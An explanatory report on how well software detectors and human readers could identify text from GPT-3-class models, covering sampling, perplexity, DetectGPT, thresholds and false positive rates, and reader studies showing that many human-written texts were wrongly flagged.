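# Detecting GPT-3-era machine text: the limits of detectors and readers, and the risk of false accusation

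## What is a GPT-3-class model, and how does a detector judge a text?

Machine-text detection is the attempt to tell from a passage itself whether a person or a computer program wrote it. Researchers worked on the problem well before 2020, but it became an everyday one between 2020 and 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 and the models that followed it, up to the first ChatGPT. Their prose was fluent enough that teachers, editors and ordinary readers could not reliably recognize it. Some turned to detectors, programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-written. A flag is a judgment by a detector or a reader that a text is machine-written, and either can wrongly flag a text that a person wrote entirely on their own.

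*Machine Generated Text*, a survey by Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), defines machine text as any natural-language text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended". This includes a student's own essay after a chatbot has corrected its grammar. Most detectors nonetheless classify texts as either human or machine. Mixed text, which both a person and a machine wrote or edited, fits neither category well.

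### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its predictions depend on numerical settings called parameters, which are adjusted during training on a very large amount of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. In June 2020, OpenAI opened the model to a limited group of outside users. The service returned a continuation of whatever text a user submitted, intended to match its pattern (OpenAI, 2020).

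GPT-3 continues a text, which may not mean doing what the text asks. Jan Leike of OpenAI said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a random web page might do so. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote example answers and ranked several outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on the results. InstructGPT answered the Moon request with a simple sentence about people going there and taking pictures. It became OpenAI's default model in January 2022.

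ChatGPT came out at the end of that year; AIwire (2022), writing on 6 December, put its public debut in the previous week. According to OpenAI (2022), it started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI tuned it for conversation with much the same human-feedback method. In this report, "GPT-3-class model" means GPT-3, its instruction-following versions, or GPT-3.5.

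Studies usually name the exact model version, which is a safer guide than the family label because sources group the models differently. *davinci* is the original GPT-3. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) groups *text-davinci-001* with GPT-3 and *text-davinci-002*, *text-davinci-003* and *gpt-3.5-turbo* with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, puts all three *text-davinci* versions under InstructGPT. OpenAI shut down *davinci* and the *text-davinci* models on 4 January 2024 and set 23 October 2026 as the end date for *gpt-3.5-turbo*. Outsiders can no longer generate new text with the original GPT-3, so the evidence on detecting it comes from studies that collected samples while it was running.

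### How such a model writes

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) point out in their survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that training on human feedback changes the probabilities but not this procedure.

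The way the software draws each token strongly affects the prose. If it always takes the most probable token, the output is repetitive and the same every time. If it draws freely from the whole vocabulary, it will eventually pick an odd token, because thousands of unlikely tokens together make up a sizeable share of the probability. Two common compromises restrict the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

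Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the text so far is "The bus was late, so she", and the model gives "walked" 60%, "waited" 30% and "sang" 10% (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%.

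Users who want fluent text therefore have a reason to sample mostly from the words the model ranks as most likely. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, called such sampling biased but apparently necessary for fluent output, and noted that forcing a model to use improbable words makes its text less coherent. Brown and colleagues relied on the same effect to produce deliberately bad news articles for comparison, using a far smaller model, giving it no headline, and increasing the randomness of its word choices. Ordinary machine text thus contains a surplus of likely words, which detectors look for in different ways.

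### What detectors measure

The most direct method is to train a classifier. The developer collects many texts, labels each one human or machine, and adjusts a program until its scores separate the two groups. The program can then score new texts. Some classifiers use features a person has chosen, such as sentence structure or style. Others start from an existing language model and learn directly from the examples. OpenAI built the second kind for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by training a language model called RoBERTa on millions of GPT-2 samples.

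If machine text overuses safe words or stock phrases, a classifier will learn those patterns from its training examples without anyone specifying them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, partly because the human trainers preferred longer answers. But a classifier also learns features particular to its training examples, including their subject matter. In the tests reported in *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the RoBERTa detectors worked well on English news, did markedly worse on medical research text and failed on German.

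A predictability test needs no labelled examples. It runs the passage through a language model and records, token by token, the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if each had been picked from ten equally likely candidates. The perplexity is also 10 if half the tokens have a probability of one in two and the other half one in fifty, so the average can hide a few surprising words. Low perplexity means the text is predictable. Software that mostly picks the most probable tokens tends to produce text with low perplexity, and a detector of this type flags a text whose perplexity is low enough.

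GLTR, the tool that Gehrmann and colleagues built, keeps the detail that an average throws away. For each word it looks up where that word stood in the scoring model's ranking of possible next words, and colours it:

| Colour | Rank of the word among the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Green | Top 10 |
| Yellow | Top 100 |
| Red | Top 1,000 |
| Purple | Lower than that |

One GPT-2 sample was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple words. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. Across the test collection, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did. People also used unlikely words in places where the model's prediction was nearly certain, which sampling software seldom does.

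These methods all measure word choice, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote a text. A person who writes plain or formulaic prose can also score as predictable. The result also depends on which model does the scoring. Ideally, it is the model suspected of writing the text, but OpenAI did not let outsiders obtain the necessary word probabilities from ChatGPT, so testers had to use a different model. When Mitchell and colleagues scored texts with a different model from the one that wrote them, detection got worse.

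Their own method, DetectGPT, asks how a text's probability compares with that of near-copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a follow-up, sums up the procedure as perturb, score and compare:

1. Blank out pairs of neighbouring words at random until about 15% of the passage is gone, and have a separate language model fill the gaps. Repeat this to get up to 100 slightly different versions.
2. Use the suspected model to compute the log probability of the original and of each version. (This is the logarithm of all the token probabilities multiplied together. It is negative, and the closer to zero, the more probable the text.)
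3. Subtract the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original, and divide by how much the versions vary among themselves. A large positive result counts as a sign of machine text.

Suppose two passages of equal length both have a log probability of −200. They have the same perplexity, so a perplexity test cannot tell them apart. Altered versions of the first average −215, and altered versions of the second average −201. If the altered versions typically vary by 5, dividing each drop by 5 gives scores of 3 and 0.2, and DetectGPT would flag only the first passage.

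The method assumes that a model's own output sits near a local peak of probability. The model picks likely tokens as it writes, so almost any change to its text lowers the probability. A human author picks words for other reasons, so a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on 500 news articles and on machine versions from four models, and the drop was consistently larger for the machine versions. The method takes more computing than a perplexity test because it also has to score every altered version, and it works best with access to the model that wrote the text.

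### The threshold and the two errors

A score becomes a flag only when someone sets a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Suppose a tester runs 100 human texts and 100 machine texts through a detector that scores from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 55 | 5 |
| 20–39 | 25 | 10 |
| 40–59 | 10 | 15 |
| 60–79 | 8 | 30 |
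| 80–100 | 2 | 40 |

If the detector flags every text that scores 60 or more, it catches 70 of the 100 machine texts, a true positive rate of 70%. It also flags 10 of the 100 human texts, a false positive rate of 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector correctly flags 70 machine texts and clears 90 human texts, so 160 of its 200 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 80%.

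If the tester raises the threshold to 80, the same detector flags only 2 human texts instead of 10, but it catches just 40 machine texts and misses the other 60. Accuracy falls to 69%. Because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, the stricter setting looks worse even though it wrongly flags fewer people.

A false accusation comes only from a false positive, when a detector labels a person's writing as machine text. A miss, when machine text passes as human, may still matter a great deal to a teacher or an editor. Fraser and colleagues give the protection of human writers as a reason to want a very low false positive rate. Some researchers therefore fix that rate in advance, for instance at 1%, and report how much machine text the detector still catches.

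Many studies instead report AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 10,000 pairings of one machine text with one human text. Counting a pair from the same score band as half a win, the machine text wins about 8,870 of them, for an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC is the same whether the threshold is 60 or 80, so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show how many innocent authors a given threshold would flag. None of these figures alone gives the chance that a particular flagged text came from a machine, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of machine texts in the group the text came from.

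A detector also produces a different kind of result from a plagiarism checker. A plagiarism checker searches existing documents for matching passages, which accuser and accused can both read side by side. A detector does not find a source document, and normally none exists, because the model writes new text and may word it differently the next time. Gehrmann and colleagues aimed to capture "the statistical signature and not the content of text". A page of green words or a score of 85 shows that the wording is of a type that language models tend to produce. It does not identify a model, a prompt or a person who ran one, and an author who disputes the flag has no second text to compare.

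## Could readers tell GPT-3 text from human writing?

A reader who suspects that a machine wrote a passage usually has only the text to judge by, as a detector does. Researchers have tested that judgment by asking people to sort unlabelled human and machine texts. On GPT-3 text, people without special practice did about as well as chance. Most people do little better on text from newer models, but a small group of practised readers does far better.

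### OpenAI's news articles

OpenAI ran one of the first tests of this question and reported it in the paper that introduced GPT-3. The team took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com, where the real articles averaged 215 words, and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the US read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-step scale from very likely human to very likely machine. The middle step was "I don't know", and the team excluded those answers when calculating accuracy.

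People were right 86% of the time on the deliberately bad articles that the team made for comparison. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest model in the ordinary series, between 60% and 68% for the next five sizes, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 52% for the full GPT-3. The margin of error for the full GPT-3 ran from 49% to 54%, so that result is consistent with guessing. People spent longer on the articles from bigger models and still did worse on them.

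The 200-word articles in the first test may have been too short for readers to judge well. Ippolito and colleagues had found, with earlier models, that readers do better on longer excerpts, so the OpenAI team repeated the test with 12 world news stories from Reuters and GPT-3 versions that averaged 498 words. Readers were 88% accurate on the deliberately bad articles and again 52% accurate on GPT-3's. The main change was that they answered "I don't know" more often, about 11% of the time on the GPT-3 quiz compared with 8% with the shorter articles.

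The averages hide large differences between articles. The most convincing one reported that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage, and only 12% of the verdicts on it were right. It wrongly claimed that a tenth of the church had left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, when the two churches actually merged that year. Few readers would know this, and the claim reads like ordinary background in a news story.

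The GPT-3 article that readers identified most easily was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo. In it, the television host Megyn Kelly says "You can change your mind" three times in a row. Only 61% of judgments about the article were right. The OpenAI team listed false facts, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as possible clues, but added that readers often miss them.

### Stories, news and recipes

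These accuracy figures don't show how often readers mistook human writing for machine text, which matters most to an author under suspicion. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) gives enough detail to calculate that rate.

The researchers recruited 780 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $1.25 to judge five texts. Each person saw one kind of text (short stories, local news or recipes) and one model, either GPT-3 or GPT-2. Human and machine texts were equally likely. The researchers cut each text at the first sentence end after 100 words. The human stories came from a Reddit writing forum and all began "Once upon a time", and the models were given the same opening. For news, the models got a headline and first sentence to continue, and for recipes a title and a list of ingredients.

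Readers correctly judged whether a human or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers agreed with each other about GPT-3 texts little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.03, 0.05 and 0.00 for the three kinds of text on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yet they were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, choosing "definitely human" or "definitely machine" for about half the texts in both cases.

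About two thirds of the answers in the GPT-3 groups were "human". Readers therefore missed most of the machine texts, flagging 36% of the stories, 37% of the news and 34% of the recipes. The share of human texts they flagged follows from these figures. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts flagged and the share of human texts cleared, which gives:

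human texts flagged = 1 + machine texts flagged − 2 × accuracy

Readers mistook 40% of human-written stories for machine text (1 + 0.36 − 0.96). The rate was 35% for news and 34% for recipes, an average of about 36%. Clark and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the rounded numbers in their table. Untrained readers suspected human authors about as often as they suspected GPT-3, so their suspicions did not indicate who wrote the text.

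The reasons readers gave help explain this. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of them, and the largest group, 45, concerned spelling, grammar or punctuation. These are poor clues to a model that writes clean sentences, and readers drew opposite conclusions from them. One reader thought AI usually had terrible grammar, while another took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human author because "A computer would know better." Others relied on beliefs about what machines cannot do, such as the reader who judged a text human "Because it talked about love which robots know nothing about."

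The researchers then tried to train 1,170 new participants, using the same GPT-3 and human texts. One group got written advice to look for repetition and false statements and to be wary of grammar and style as clues. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess. The last group practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text that opened the same way. The figures below are averages over stories, news and recipes, and the last column is calculated as before.

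| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| Written advice | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Three practice texts | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 50% | 44% |

Only the practice texts improved accuracy by more than chance could easily explain, and the gain was not reliable within any single kind of text. Practice made people more willing to suspect a machine, so they caught more GPT-3 text, but they did not get better at recognizing human writing. They also became more confident, and their "definitely" answers rose from about half to about 65%.

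### What careful reading can find

GPT-3 text still had flaws. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked readers to find problems in a paragraph rather than guess who wrote it. They paid online workers $40 to take a training course and a test, and kept those who scored at least 90 out of 100. These workers read news paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens without knowing their source. They highlighted every problem, gave it one of ten labels, such as "redundant", "bad math" or "commonsense", and explained the choice. The project, called Scarecrow, collected more than 41,000 highlighted passages.

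Ordinary people could find many errors this way. The researchers marked up one example themselves, a GPT-3 paragraph about a rumoured Apple car. In it, Apple develops a Lincoln Navigator, which is another company's car, and hires Burberry's head of product design to bring its software and hardware together. Across the collection, GPT-3 made fewer errors of fact and common sense than smaller models did, and human news writing had the fewest. A patient reader in 2021 could therefore look for such errors as signs of machine text.

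The workers also marked errors in human paragraphs. Human paragraphs drew the most labels for technical jargon and for claims the reader would have to look up, which Dou and colleagues count as difficulties for the reader, not errors. The number of faults in GPT-3 text depended heavily on the sampling settings. When the software always chose the most likely word, GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller GPT-2 XL, but with an added penalty for repeating words, GPT-3's text had as few apparent errors as the human paragraphs. A contradiction is a real fault, but people write them too, and a text without one could still be machine-written.

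Many real texts begin with human writing and continue with machine writing, and readers find it hard to see where the change happens. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues tested this with a game for students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Each passage had ten sentences and began with human writing. Players saw one sentence at a time and had to stop at the first one written by a machine. The machine text came from versions of GPT-2 and from CTRL, another model of the time, but not from GPT-3, so the results probably overstate how well readers would detect GPT-3 text.

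Players picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. When a passage contained machine text, they stopped somewhere inside that text 72.3% of the time. In some rounds the researchers spliced in a different news article instead of machine text, expecting everybody to notice. Players averaged 2.75 points out of 5 on these rounds, compared with 2.08 overall, which means many of them missed even a change of subject.

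Players varied greatly in skill, and some improved. One group received course credit for taking part, regardless of score, and did not improve with practice. Another received a detailed guide to the errors that models make, along with credit in proportion to their scores, and their scores rose over time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward, but in an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score.

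### Mistakes that readers share

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found that readers made systematic errors when judging texts in which people describe themselves. Such errors can do more harm than random guesses, which are wrong in different directions. The researchers collected real profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and people on a dating site, then trained models further on these profiles to write new ones. A version of GPT-2 wrote the Airbnb profiles, and a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, smaller than the full-size GPT-3, wrote the others.

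In the three main experiments of a six-experiment study with 4,600 participants, readers were 50% to 52% accurate at telling machine-written profiles from human ones. Accuracy did not improve when some participants were offered a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right, or when others were told after each answer whether it was correct. The texts were short, with 30 to 60 words in the Airbnb profiles and 60 to 90 in the freelancers' profiles. In the two experiments with longer profiles, the median reader spent about 14 seconds on each.

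Participants still agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce. Since they were mostly wrong together, Jakesch and colleagues looked for the cues they had in common, and compared the profiles that readers suspected with the ones a machine had actually written:

| Feature of the profile | Effect on readers | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | More suspicion | More often machine |
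| Grammatical errors | More suspicion | More often human |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | More suspicion | More often human |
| First-person words, family topics | Less suspicion | No clear link |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of machine text. A simple rule that flagged a profile whenever at least one of three raters called it nonsensical or repetitive reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly. The other cues readers used cancelled out this small advantage. The researchers also exploited readers' mistakes by training software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then using it to choose among machine-written ones. Readers judged the chosen profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real people's profiles. The other 48% or so of judgments on real people's profiles were some form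 of doubt, including "not sure".

When readers rely on the same cues, several may suspect the same author for the same bad reason. If three people distrust the same unusual phrase, their agreement doesn't give an accusation three independent pieces of evidence. The writer may simply have an unusual vocabulary or make grammatical mistakes.

### What later studies found

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-3, but the results for ordinary readers have changed little. In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite excerpts of about 100 words from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. They showed 119 people five pairs of originals and rewrites, and gave them 90 seconds per pair to identify the rewrite. Few were native English speakers, though all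 had a good command of the language. They got 297 of 595 answers right, or 49.9%.

A simple program that looked only at individual words and punctuation reached 98% on excerpts from the same set. The rewrites used a wider range of synonyms, replacing "said" with "remarked" or "responded" and "door" with "entrance". Each substitution looks natural by itself, and a person with 90 seconds to judge 100 words cannot compare their frequency with that in thousands of other excerpts. The age of the novels also helped the program, since GPT-4.1 tended to replace British English of the 1920s and 1930s with modern American usage.

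Other studies report accuracy separately for human and machine texts. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes an experiment in which Fiedler and Döpke gave 63 university lecturers excerpts that resembled German student theses. The lecturers recognized 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones, so they suspected 36% of the human texts, the same proportion as Clark and colleagues' untrained readers. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Richter and Larsson in which accuracy was as little as 32% on machine texts and 67% on human texts, so those readers also suspected about a third of the human texts.

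The main exception is an experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), reported in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid people $2 per article to read English non-fiction of under 1,000 words, decide whether a person or a machine had written it, and explain the decision in a paragraph. The human articles came from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each, a model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, publication and target length.

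Four participants never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They labeled 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. A fifth, who edited machine text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well on the same 60 articles. These five experts went on to judge 300 articles in five batches of 60, half of them written by humans. The batches grew harder, and included articles that a model had paraphrased and others by OpenAI's o1-pro, which had been told to avoid every giveaway the experts had named so far.

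| Reader | Machine articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Worst batch (of 30 human articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 7 flagged |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 9 flagged |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2 flagged |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 4 flagged |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2 flagged |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 0 flagged |

The majority vote misjudged one of 300 articles, mistaking a machine article for a human one. Only one of the detectors in the comparison, the commercial program Pangram, did as well. Software has since become very accurate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents.

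The five experts' majority vote was much safer than any one expert's judgment. Together they wrongly flagged human articles in 42 of 750 judgments, but no human article drew the three flags needed for a majority. It helped that they tended to look at different things. One concentrated on names (63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o included an Emily or a Sarah), another on how natural the quotations sounded, and another on whether the article flowed. Jakesch and colleagues' readers, by contrast, shared the same mistaken cues.

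### Why a few readers do so much better

Practice seems to be the main reason experts did better than non-experts. Russell and colleagues gave both groups the same first 60 articles at the same rate of pay and asked both for written explanations, so neither longer texts nor more careful reading can account for the difference. The non-experts suspected any "fancy" word or neutral tone, while the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Someone who drafts with a chatbot every day sees a lot of text they know is machine-written, which is probably better training than three examples at the start of an online task.

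Other results fit this explanation. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), literature experts who read 60 texts by GPT-4 and a human novelist got better at recognizing GPT-4 as they went along, although nobody told them who had written what. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, participants also improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake". Teachers reading many essays may likewise become less accurate and more likely to suspect machine writing.

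Few readers in 2021 could have had much practice at spotting GPT-3 text, because few people used the model every day. Skill gained since then may not transfer to text from that period. Russell and colleagues' experts learned from chatbots and their stock phrases, whereas the original GPT-3 imitated the text it was continuing. An expert who easily spots a ChatGPT essay could still do poorly on a GPT-3 news story from 2020.

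The studies also differ in text length and task. Russell and colleagues' articles could run to nearly 1,000 words, and the model had to invent openings, quotations and conclusions. The detective excerpts had about 100 words, and the rewrite kept the author's plot, characters and much of the dialogue, so readers had only the wording to judge by. Nobody has shown that the five experts could detect such rewrites. Longer texts give practised readers more evidence, but length alone is not enough for unpractised readers, as the OpenAI team found with its 500-word articles.

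### "I can just tell"

Some people who say they can recognize machine text are right, but those who are wrong sound much the same. In a study by Russell and colleagues, non-experts rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 while guessing, and experts rated theirs at 4.4. Readers who call a book machine-made in an Amazon review might be practised users who recognize the style or might be mistaken, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of such reviews, leaves open which. Giving a plausible reason doesn't show that a reader is right either. About 31% of the experts' explanations for wrongly flagging a human article mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

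A reader's claim to recognize machine text is easy to test with a mix of unlabeled human and machine texts, similar in kind and length to the disputed one. The test should include many human texts, because a reader who wrongly flags one in ten still has about a 4% chance of flagging none out of 30. It should also cover more than one model. Expert 2 flagged none of the 30 human articles in the first batch, where the machine articles came from GPT-4o. In the next batch, where they came from Anthropic's Claude, which Expert 2 had never used, Expert 2 wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles.

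## How often were software detectors right about GPT-3 text?

Software could find patterns in GPT-3 text that readers missed. A detector trained on one model's output recognized new text from that model about nine times in ten. Detectors did much worse on text from models they had not been trained on, sometimes no better than guessing. This mismatch was common between 2020 and 2023, because OpenAI replaced its models several times and most detectors were trained on output from older ones.

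### The detector built for GPT-2

When GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI already had a public detector, which it had released in late 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained two sizes of RoBERTa to distinguish that model's output from WebText, the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The detector identified about 95% of the GPT-2 text. OpenAI considered this too low to rely on the detector alone, and advised combining it with human judgment and data about where a text came from.

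OpenAI also found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to classify, and it expected the trend to continue. Accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, so a detector trained on text sampled one way could do badly on text sampled another way. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and its users could choose their own sampling settings.

In a much later test, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran the smaller RoBERTa version on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages from four 2025 models. It flagged 95% of the human passages as machine-written with the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% with the threshold at 0.9.

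A badly placed threshold can do this even to a good detector, for example if human texts score around 0.95 and machine texts around 0.99. But this detector's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also poor, between 0.40 and 0.78 depending on the model and the kind of text. For news it was below 0.5 with all four models, so the detector tended to give human articles higher machine scores than machine-written ones. Part of the failure may be due to the human passages, half of which came from novels, which are quite unlike the web pages in WebText.

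These figures come from models several generations after GPT-3, so they don't measure the detector's error rates on GPT-3 text. But they show that a detector with a 95% catch rate at release can become useless while it is still free to download.

### Why unfamiliar text defeats a classifier

A typical classifier has two labels, human and machine, and its scores for the two add up to one. It has no third score for text unlike anything in its training data, so it must label every new text as either human or machine.

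The score can also be extreme when the text is unlike the training data. Suppose a classifier scores text only by how many rare words it contains, and its training data had one to four per hundred words in machine texts and five to ten in human texts. If a person wrote safety instructions with no rare words, the classifier would score them as more machine-like than any machine text it was trained on. Real classifiers use many features, but they can go wrong in the same way.

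Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on text from a model it wasn't trained on. They took the openings of human-written news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia entries, and had 13 models continue them to about 120 tokens. The models included *text-davinci-003*, GPT-4, several sizes of GPT-2 and some openly available models. They then trained a separate classifier on each model's text. On new text from the same model, the classifiers averaged about 94% to 96% accuracy in each of the three kinds of writing.

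No classifier worked on text from all 13 models, and classifiers trained on other model families had particular trouble with the two OpenAI models. Pu and colleagues tried three ways of covering every model at once. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector | GPT-3, news | GPT-3, reviews | GPT-4, news | GPT-4, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
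| One classifier trained on all 13 models | 87.0% | 93.7% | 88.2% | 94.4% |
| Majority vote of 13 separate classifiers | 52.9% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| One classifier trained without GPT-3 or GPT-4 text | 52.3% | 62.6% | 42.7% | 62.8% |

The majority vote failed because most of the detectors had not been trained on text from GPT-3 or GPT-4, and they outvoted the few that could recognize it. The expert readers in the last section did well by majority vote because nearly all of them were good judges individually.

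The 42.7% accuracy also implies a minimum rate of false flags. Accuracy here is the average of the results on human and machine texts, so the classifier cleared at most 85.4% of the human articles, the figure if it caught none of the GPT-4 news. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 14.6% of them.

Detectors did better on text from models related to the ones they were trained on. A classifier trained only on GPT-3 text scored 3.6 percentage points lower on GPT-4 news and 1.5 lower on GPT-4 reviews than one trained on GPT-4 text. Pu and colleagues guess that the smaller model leaves similar traces but a wider range of them. A developer could therefore build a partly effective detector by training it on text from an earlier model by the same company, provided that the company let outsiders use that model.

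### When the detector knows the model

A classifier trained on text from the right model has a large advantage over readers, as an experiment in Danish shows. Almasi and Schiønning (2023), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-3 for Synthetic Danish News Generation*, fine-tuned *text-davinci-002* on 1,209 articles from the news site of the broadcaster TV 2, then had it write articles from real headlines and subheadings. The texts were short because the researchers cut the real articles to 100 to 150 words.

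In an online survey, 120 native Danish speakers each judged 16 articles, half of them real. The researchers also trained three detectors on 1,218 labelled articles and tested them on the 96 articles from the survey. Two detectors relied only on which words an article contained and how often. The third was a version of BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, that had previously been trained mainly on Norwegian text, with some Danish.

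| Judge | Accuracy | Human articles flagged | Machine articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 readers | 58.1% | 37.4% | 46.4% |
| Word counts | 80.2% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| Word counts, weighted by rarity | 80.2% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| BERT classifier | 92.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |

The readers suspected more than a third of the human articles of being machine-written, much like the readers in the English studies. Even those who said they were completely sure were right only 69% of the time. One machine article, about the government of Greenland dropping plans for oil drilling, fooled 17 of its 20 readers, but all three programs identified it as machine-written.

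Almasi and Schiønning attribute the difference mainly to word choice. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always took its most probable next token, apart from a small penalty for repeating itself. The articles therefore contained a surplus of likely words, which programs can count but readers hardly notice. Many GPT-3 users chose a higher temperature, which would have made the text less uniform and harder for programs to detect.

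The 92.7% is close to a best case for another reason. The classifier was trained on more than a thousand articles from the same site, model and settings as the test, while 78% of the readers had never seen a GPT-3 text. The classifier still flagged 6 of the 48 human articles as machine-written. One was a report about a gas pipeline that a Danish appeals board had halted to protect dormice and bats, which both word-counting programs had classified as human-written. With so few human articles, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%.

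The two word-counting programs agreed almost completely, including on many of their mistakes. If two detectors work the same way, a second flag on a disputed text may add little to the first.

### DetectGPT without training examples

DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies, needs no training examples, so it avoids the problem of the unfamiliar model as long as the tester can get word probabilities from the model under suspicion. OpenAI's service supplied them for GPT-3. Mitchell and colleagues reported that AUROC stayed high even for the largest models the public could use at the time, a group that included GPT-3. Their detailed comparison used openly available models, with 500 texts for each test:

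| Text | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | Best older method on GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Short stories | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

DetectGPT clearly improved detection of machine-written news, but it did worse on the larger model in every row, and a simpler test based on word ranks did slightly better on that model's stories.

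Even with an AUROC above 0.9, the share of machine texts a detector catches depends heavily on how many false flags the user will accept. Suppose the scores of human texts and of machine texts form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts then catches about 83% of machine texts at an AUROC of 0.99, about 50% at 0.95, and only about 12% at 0.79. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but a tester who wanted to protect human authors would have had to let a lot of machine text through.

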